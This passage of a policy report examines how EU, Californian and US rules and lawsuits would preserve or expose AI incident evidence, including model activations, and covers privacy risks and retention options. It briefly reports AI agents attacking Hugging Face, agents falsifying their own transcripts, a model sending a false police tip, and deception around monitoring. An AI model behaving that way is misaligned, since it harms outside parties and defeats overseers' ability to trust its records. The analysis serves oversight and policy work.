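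| Rule | Does it cover the companion? | What must companies keep? | Can anyone demand the model's internals? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Probably not | Event logs, for at least six months | Source code in some cases | No general right to the reports |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Only if it caused serious harm | Incident documentation for five years, under a voluntary code | Yes, including weights | Nothing that counts as a business secret |
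| California's SB 53 | Only if someone was injured or died, and perhaps not then | No incident evidence | No inspection power | State summaries from 2027 |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | Probably not | Weights, logs and reasoning, voluntarily | No | Whatever the company shares |
| US lawsuits | Yes, if the user sues | Relevant records, once a lawsuit is likely | Yes, with a court's approval | Whatever the court doesn't seal |

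### Do "logs" include activations?

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to log events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

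"Logs" almost certainly doesn't include activations, although an activation might count as an "event" on a very broad reading. The article gives only one detailed list of what logs must contain, and everything on it happens outside the model. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the logs must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also place the Act's effect at the level of server logs, four ranks below accelerator memory in their order of volatility. The logs could include an alarm from a probe, if the company runs one, because an alarm helps to identify a risk.

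Article 19 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, whereas some developers keep conversations for only 30 days. But outside biometric identification, Article 12 doesn't specify that the logs must contain the exact input, which is needed to recompute the activations.

*Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that the system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. The outer limit is normally 15 days. A provider can establish this link without knowing what happened inside the model. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Of these rules, this is the closest to a duty to preserve a model. The artificialintelligenceact.eu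 page for *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, at least 16 months before the logging duty starts.

A companion chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, so these rules are unlikely to help its user.

### The Commission's power to inspect a model

Other parts of the Act cover the models that such products run on. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and to national authorities (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*).

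A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can report incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, developers submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Reports must include the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis, and developers must keep all related documentation for at least five years. A root cause analysis could draw on activations, but the developer chooses its methods, and a developer that never reads the activations will have no documentation about them to keep.

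Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from developers beyond what they report, and developers that give incomplete or misleading answers face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model directly if those answers are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk across the EU.

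*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the European Commission request the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. Activations are the most obvious example of a model's state during an interaction, though the provision doesn't name them. Permission to modify that state would cover steering. Even if the provision didn't cover activations, inspectors with the weights could read them.

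This power applies to the model as it exists when the inspectors arrive. To investigate the companion's sixtieth turn, they would have to recompute its activations from the old weights and the conversation. Neither Article 92 nor the July regulation requires the developer to have kept either.

Under the regulation, the Commission rather than the developer appoints any outside experts, and it must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. It would therefore have to consider METR's agreement with Anthropic before appointing METR. The Commission can also require a developer to turn off logging that would record the inspectors' actions.

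The public would probably learn much less than the inspectors. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the European Commission must not disclose business secrets or other confidential information. Even the company under investigation may have to rely on outside lawyers and experts to read parts of the file. An incident tracker might learn that the Commission had found a violation without seeing the scores behind the finding.

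### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

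At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office added that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already examined the definition, which New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth requires no injury, but an incident has to meet all of these conditions:

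- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

On the first condition, Arnold and Llerena pointed out in July that public accounts didn't establish whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the agents arguably met the second, because the exercise tested hacking skill and OpenAI had not designed it to bring out deception or an attack on a real company. They considered the third the hardest to meet.

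METR's 26 August report that agents falsified parts of their own transcripts makes the first condition easier to meet, but the state had already given its view by then. That timing supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that companies would need to know the results of an investigation before they could tell whether they had to report. Internal evidence might not settle the matter either. Anthropic had access to Mythos 5's activations and still found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

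A report would not have contained much anyway, because the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, as Arnold and Llerena note. California's reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, according to Sidley, though LAist reports that the state will start publishing an account of reported incidents in 2027.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, but private individuals can't sue over a missing report. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack. If it leads to subpoenas, the state could get far more evidence than SB 53 would have given it.

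New York's law sets up an office to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that reporting should extend to everyone involved in deploying a model. This would matter for the companion, because the start-up holds the system prompt and may have the only complete copy of the conversation.

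### What would a better law preserve?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, uses the Hugging Face attack to identify gaps in American and European rules. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

GovAI, a research organization, recommends that reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that independent investigators examine the most serious cases and that governments try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some of the consequences if they report early and candidly. Its other recommendations concern identifying which agent did what and checking that companies carry out their plans to fix failures.

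For mechanism labels, the most important recommendation is that the law should specify what data developers must preserve. The list would not have to include activations, because investigators could recompute them when needed from the exact input, the version record and the weights. Preserving these would cost a tiny fraction of what storing activations would, since text takes up little space and one copy of the weights would serve every conversation with that version of the model.

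Other proposals put less emphasis on evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security. Monitoring might detect an attack sooner, but it would not by itself oblige anyone to keep the model or hand over its internals. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported on 18 November that California's own recommendations for new legislation include ongoing oversight of developers.

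### The federal practices of October 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but its government has begun to ask for incident reports. In October, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, then asked a senior defence official to design the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

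On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating AI agents. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company should respond to an incident by preserving the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints, logs and any actions its controls rejected, as far as the investigation requires. It should also have tamper-resistant, timestamped logs good enough to reconstruct what the agent did, including its reasoning. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also includes the training, evaluation and deployment environments in the evidence to preserve.

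This list also omits activations, but a company that followed it closely would have almost everything it needed to recompute them. It would also have the checkpoints, which could help establish when a behaviour appeared during training. The agencies recommend that people verify key facts and that models from a different family check the analysis. METR didn't have that protection when GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of an attack that Sol had taken part in.

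A developer can preserve evidence of an incident only if the evidence still exists when someone notices the incident. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it only in late September. A company that deleted its transcripts every month would have already deleted the relevant ones by then.

The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. If the start-up had told its companion to be kind, an insult might technically break those limits, but the definition fits an agent that enters the wrong computer system much better than one that writes a cruel sentence. If a new system prompt had told the companion to be harsh, the insult would not be uninstructed. So whether the practices apply depends partly on the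 cause that the coder is trying to find.

NIST may eventually say more about internal evidence. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans work on logging that could add forensic evidence and measurements taken from AI systems as they run to its guidance.

### Getting model evidence through a lawsuit

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial through a process called discovery. Under the federal rules, a party can ask to inspect, copy, test or sample electronic data that the other side controls, and most states have similar rules. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records. Discovery is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because a user can seek evidence without first showing that the incident fits a statutory category.

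The word "test" could be important. A company generally doesn't have to create new records for its opponent, so the developer could reply that the companion's activations no longer exist. But if the weights and the conversation still exist, the user's expert could ask to run the conversation through the model under a confidentiality order. A judge would weigh the expense and the risk to trade secrets against how much the result would help decide the case. Replaying one conversation is inexpensive, which favours the user. The developer could argue that a hostility score has little bearing on negligence, and this might well persuade a judge if the dispute is about missing warnings or poor testing.

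No court in a chatbot harm case appears to have publicly ordered a developer to produce a model's weights or activations. The nearest precedent for short-lived data is *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), in which film studios sued TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files. The site's server briefly held users' requests in working memory without saving them. A federal court in California ruled that this data was electronically stored information and ordered the site to start preserving it. The court didn't punish TorrentSpy for the data already lost, and said its ruling shouldn't require every litigant to save the contents of working memory.

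By analogy, a court could order a developer to record activations from future conversations, but this would not recover the activations from the companion's sixtieth turn. The film studios also wanted a modest amount of text, which takes far less storage than activations. An order to keep the weights and the transcript would be much easier to justify. Courts have overridden deletion schedules before, as when a judge ordered OpenAI in 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations for a copyright case.

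Lawsuits may also make companies more careful about what they investigate. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The National Law Review article advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction so that legal privilege can protect the results. If the developer computed the companion's hostility scores in such an investigation, the user might not be able to obtain them. However, the weights and the transcript would not become privileged just because a lawyer had them examined.

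The same article predicts that the federal practices will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. A plaintiff could then ask why a company had deleted a model version that the government recommends keeping after an incident. The argument would be stronger in a case about an agent's attack than in one about an AI companion, because the practices were written for agent attacks.

### Who could obtain the companion's activations?

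None of these rules obliges the developer to recompute the activations because of one hostile reply.

If the user lived in the EU, the Commission would have the clearest power to demand access, but it would need one of the two grounds in Article 92. A single insult would hardly count as a systemic risk, but the Commission would have a better case if a change to a popular model had affected millions of people, as GPT-4o's flattery did. Because the start-up builds on the developer's model, it could complain to the AI Office, but it would have to allege that the developer had broken the Act, and the office could ask for documents instead of access to the model.

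If the user had been seriously harmed, for example by injuring themselves after the conversation, the developer might have to report the incident in the EU. In California, the developer would have to report it only if the injury fell into one of SB 53's categories, such as a loss of control over the model, and a hostile reply might not count as a loss of control. Even then, the state would receive only a short summary. The user could also report the incident to California directly, but the office that receives the report could not use SB 53 to inspect the model.

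A lawsuit is therefore the user's most realistic route. However, the start-up's terms might require private arbitration instead, where discovery is usually narrower. The user would also need to bring the developer into the case, because the start-up has never had the weights. The case could easily take more than a year, and the conversation might be deleted within weeks, so the most useful step would be to quickly send both companies a letter asking them to preserve the conversation, the system prompt, the record of which model version replied, and that version's weights.

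An incident tracker could not do any of this, because it has no claim against either company. It could still use the results if they became public. But if the case settled, or the court sealed the expert's report, the database entry would still have to be based on the same dozen screenshots.

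## What would retained internal states expose, and can that be limited?

The companion's user had confided things they did not want their family to know. If the developer had kept the activations from that evening, it would also have kept a record of what the user said, because someone with a model's weights can often recover the exact text from its activations.

### Recovering text from activations

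Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts to a standard language model almost always produce different activations at the last token. Researchers had long assumed that activations lose some of the text, because several operations inside a layer can turn different inputs into the same output.

The proof starts with the squared distance between the last-token activations of any two prompts. This distance is a very smooth ("real-analytic") function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on an infinitely thin set, just as a line on paper has no area. The researchers construct one set of weights for which the distance isn't zero, so it can't be zero everywhere. Randomly chosen weights therefore have zero probability of falling on the thin set, and the researchers show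 that ordinary training doesn't move them onto it.

The proof assumes random starting weights, smooth functions inside the layers and a finite number of training steps of moderate size. It doesn't cover rounding, which every computer does, so the team also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in models including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3, and found no collisions.

According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), language models are invertible only if the search for the original input is restricted to real text. Someone who can feed a model arbitrary numbers may find an input that gives nearly the same output but doesn't resemble the original. The privacy concern remains, because it is about recovering real text.

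Nikolaou and colleagues recover the text from left to right. Since later text doesn't affect a token's activations, someone who knows the text so far can try possible next tokens until one reproduces the saved activations. Suppose a toy model has three possible words after "you are": "pathetic" with activations (3, 5, 7), "lovely" with (2, 1, 7) and "tired" with (1, 4, 2). The saved activations are (3.1, 4.9, 7), slightly off because of rounding. They are 0.14 away from those for "pathetic" and more than 4 away from the other two, so the word was "pathetic".

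With GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, the method recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error from heavily compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaging about nine minutes per prompt with Llama. At Llama's speed per token, recovering the companion's 10,000-token evening conversation would take about six days on one GPU, which is too slow for reading a whole archive but feasible for targeting one person.

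The recovery tests used short prompts and models with no more than about 8 billion parameters. The method also needs the activations of every token at one layer. The last token's activations identify the whole prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to recover it efficiently from those alone. The method works by running the model, so only people who also have the weights could use it to read an archive from a closed model.

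A KV cache is no safer, because in the first layer of a model like Llama, a token's value depends only on which token it is, so someone with the weights could use the value to look up the token. Researchers have also recovered text from embeddings, single lists of numbers that search tools use to summarize a passage. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues trained a model to do this and recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, although such methods don't guarantee an exact result.

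### What an average or a single score reveals

A developer could keep one average of the activations per reply instead of the activations for each token. This would defeat the left-to-right method, but the average might still contain much of the text, since for Llama 3.1 70B it would be 16 KB, while a 200-token reply is about 800 bytes as text. The embedding results suggest that an average would reveal at least the topic and tone, and perhaps some of the wording.

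A single score can reveal something about the user even if nobody keeps the conversation. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, therapy-like conversations moved models away from their usual character. If an account's scores moved in that direction every night for a month, someone might infer that the user was in distress. That inference could be wrong, because philosophical conversations had a similar effect.

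Misuse probes can expose users more directly. Google's test probes for cyberattacks score the user's input, so a stored list of high scores would amount to a list of suspected attackers, including people who had set off false alarms. Scores can also confirm what someone said, because a person with the weights and a suspected transcript could recompute sixty scores and check whether they matched the stored ones.

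These risks matter because companies may keep scores longer than text, as Anthropic's privacy pages allowed in 2025.

### What privacy law and contracts allow

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. If a conversation linked to an account is personal data, its activations almost certainly are too, at least for a developer that has the weights and can recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should protect activations as they protect prompts. They contrast this with the view of Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data. The commissioner was considering traces of the training data, which are much harder to link to a person than activations from that person's conversation.

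Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, a company may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. The possibility of a future investigation is a weak reason to keep everyone's activations. Keeping the record of a reported incident for a few months is much easier to justify. A user can also ask for erasure, although the company may keep what it needs for legal claims. Deleting the text but keeping the activations would not really erase the conversation.

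European users also have a right to a copy of their personal data. If the developer had kept scores or activations from that evening's conversation with the companion, the user could ask for them without suing anyone. The developer could object that they contain trade secrets, and it would not have to recompute activations it had not kept. The start-up probably decides how the data is used, so the user would have to ask the start-up first.

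Contracts can prevent an AI company from keeping any evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company never logs inputs or outputs for business customers with zero-retention agreements. Such an agreement may not mention activations, but storing them would defeat its purpose, since they contain the input in another form. If the start-up behind the companion had such an agreement, only the start-up could have a complete copy of the conversation.

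For other business customers, OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. It keeps consumer chats until the user deletes them, then erases them within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason not to. In 2025, Google's Gemini app deleted conversations after 18 months by default but kept them for up to three years if human reviewers had read them. That year, Anthropic began keeping consumer chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them.

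### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

An American court overrode some of these promises in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In January, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep every conversation, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the ones that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it.

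In its June objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that people used ChatGPT for their most private thoughts and for confidential business information, and that complying with the order would take months of engineering. It also said the publishers had no evidence that deleted chats contained more of their articles than the billions of chats it already kept. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible for a few users, but the order also covered deleted chats about private matters such as illness.

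Users had little say in the order. Judge Wang refused to let a ChatGPT user join the case to oppose it, so users depended on OpenAI, whose interests happened to favour deletion. The order didn't affect customers with zero-retention agreements or large organizations on ChatGPT Enterprise. Ordinary consumers lost the most control because they could not negotiate such terms.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to retain what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites. In October, OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and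 security team could access the chats saved between April and September.

A separate dispute concerned which conversations the publishers could read. They first asked for 120 million, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI offered 20 million, then proposed handing over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 5 January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected them well enough.

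Removing those details proved difficult. OpenAI's first version, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Judge Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January. Redaction would also be a problem for anyone studying activations, because a transcript with masked names is no longer the model's exact input. Masking one name would probably change a hostility score very little, but a thousand redactions could make the recomputed activations meaningless.

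In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalize OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting logs after the May order and therefore had to replace over a million conversations in the sample. They also say it already had 78 million de-identified conversations while telling the court how hard it would be to prepare 20 million. OpenAI denies violating the order or misrepresenting what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The court appears not to have ruled on the penalties by early December. In November the publishers were also still waiting to learn whether the judge would decide copyright questions without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

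Another court gave even less weight to keeping chats private. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and then herself. British Columbia and others are suing OpenAI, which had closed her account in June 2025 for violent content but did not tell the police. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed. She allowed OpenAI to hide only instructions for making weapons and one person's name. Much of the material had already appeared in the press, and the province opposed sealing it. Even so, users can't assume that a company's promise will keep a conversation private.

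### Why developers object to keeping more

Raw activations reveal trade secrets. Their size shows the model's width, and a complete set shows its number of layers. Anthropic withholds both details even from its embedded evaluators. Activations could also help someone copy the model by training a smaller one to imitate it. The original's text provides one token to imitate at each step, while a single layer of activations from a model like Llama 3.1 70B provides 8,192 numbers per token.

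Even limited numerical outputs can reveal part of a model. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's public interface, for under $20. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "model theft" and "capability reconstruction" among seven security risks of giving outside evaluators access. Google supported the project behind the paper, and people from AI companies took part in its workshops, but the risks are real. They are much greater for an archive of billions of conversations than for one incident, and very small for a list of scores.

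An archive of activations would also give thieves another target. Stolen activations are harder to read than stolen text because the thief would also need the model's weights, so privacy is a stronger argument against storing transcripts carelessly than against storing activations. An employee with access to both the weights and the archive could still read the activations.

Developers also have a financial reason to keep less. An opponent in court may demand whatever they keep, and handling it can itself lead to a lawsuit. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users allege OpenAI misled them about outside companies reading conversations. Internal scores could be particularly damaging. If the companion's developer had stored months of rising hostility scores and done nothing, a plaintiff could argue that it knew, or should have known, that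 the chatbot was becoming abusive. The prospect of such a claim gives a company's lawyers good reason to oppose retention, although it is also a reason for the public to favour it.

### Five options compared

| What the developer keeps | What investigators can examine later | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | Any layer, token or trait | The text, to anyone with the weights, and much of the model's design | Causes outside the model, such as who edited the prompt |
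| One layer for every token | Any trait at that layer, and later layers if the weights survive | The text, to anyone with the weights, and the model's width | Earlier layers, unless someone recovers the text |
| Scores | The traits chosen beforehand | Inferences about the user's mood or intentions | Everything the developer didn't think to measure |
| Full records of flagged sessions | Any trait, in those sessions | Many of the most sensitive conversations, in one place | Slow drift, unexpected failures and ordinary sessions for comparison |
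| Exact tokens and the weights | Any layer or trait, by recomputation, and new continuations | The text, to anyone who gets into the archive | Original rounding, and any input that nobody recorded |

Keeping the internal states from only one layer saves a lot of space but protects users hardly any better than keeping those from every layer. A model computes each layer from the one before, so a developer with the weights could compute the later layers from the saved one. The developer could also recover the text and rerun the whole model. For most incidents, keeping the exact tokens and the weights is better, because investigators can examine just as much and many developers already hold nearly the same text for at least 30 days.

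Saved activations are more useful if the developer is likely to lose the weights or part of the input. They could also help confirm whether the developer replayed the right model. These are reasons to keep activations for a few serious incidents, but hardly for every user.

### What scores and triggers would miss

A developer that keeps only scores has to guess which traits will matter. Even 20 persona scores would cover only 20 directions in a space with 8,192 dimensions. If investigators later suspected that the companion had become jealous rather than hostile, they could not calculate a jealousy score from the saved ones. They also could not apply a better hostility vector that researchers had developed since. OpenAI's team identified the toxic persona feature only after seeing the misbehaviour, and probably nobody would have chosen that feature in advance.

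Saving only flagged sessions avoids this problem for conversations that set off an alarm, but a slow change may not set one off. Suppose the companion's hostility score starts at 1.4 and rises by 0.06 each turn, and the alarm goes off above 5. At turn 59 the score is 4.88, still below the threshold. The hostile reply at turn 60 then scores 5.8 and sets off the alarm. If the system saves only that turn and the ten before it, the record starts at turn 50, when the score is 4.34, and misses most of the rise.

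An alarm that adds up small deviations would work better here. If it added up how far each score exceeded 2 and went off when the total passed 10, it would go off at turn twenty-nine. But it would probably also flag many emotional conversations that never became hostile, and so collect more private material. Saving the earlier text when an alarm goes off is simpler, provided the server still has it.

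Thresholds on individual conversations are not well suited to detecting a change that affects everyone slightly. An update might make a chatbot a little more flattering in every conversation without pushing any of them over the limit. To detect this, the developer would need random samples from before and after the update. The same samples would give investigators the baseline they need to interpret a score from a flagged session.

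### Consent, encryption, time limits and independent custody

Consent works best after an incident. The companion could have a button labelled "report this and keep the evidence", which would preserve the exact tokens, the system prompt and the model version. The user in the example had already posted screenshots, so they might well have agreed. But they had probably mentioned friends or relatives who had not consented, and someone in distress may not consider carefully what they are preserving. A random sample needs separate permission, and people who give it may use the chatbot differently from those who refuse.

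Encryption protects against thieves only if the key is stored separately. The developer could hold one half of the key and an independent organization the other, so that neither could read the conversation alone. Destroying one half would make every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. Investigators would have to decrypt the text before running it through the model, so both steps should happen in a secure environment that returns only the results they need.

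Limiting how long records are kept leaves less to steal or demand. A developer could delete ordinary records after 30 days and keep reported ones until an investigation ends. But 30 days would have been too short for the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the police. A court can also suspend a time limit without asking users, as the ChatGPT order showed.

A company accused of causing harm usually controls the evidence. In the copyright case, the publishers spent two years arguing with OpenAI about what it had kept and could search. Under independent custody, an outside party could hold the encrypted conversation and log every access, while the developer kept the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list custody across organizations as an open problem for AI forensics, and there is no standard way for a provider to hand over such evidence.

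Part of this would be possible without giving the custodian any conversations. When the companion replied, the developer could send the custodian a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact tokens and a secret random number. Nobody could read the conversation from the hash, but if the developer later produced the transcript and the random number, the custodian could use them to check that nobody had altered the transcript since the hash was sent. The hash would not help if the developer had deleted the transcript. A custodian holding a full copy would still have to hand it over if a court ordered it to.
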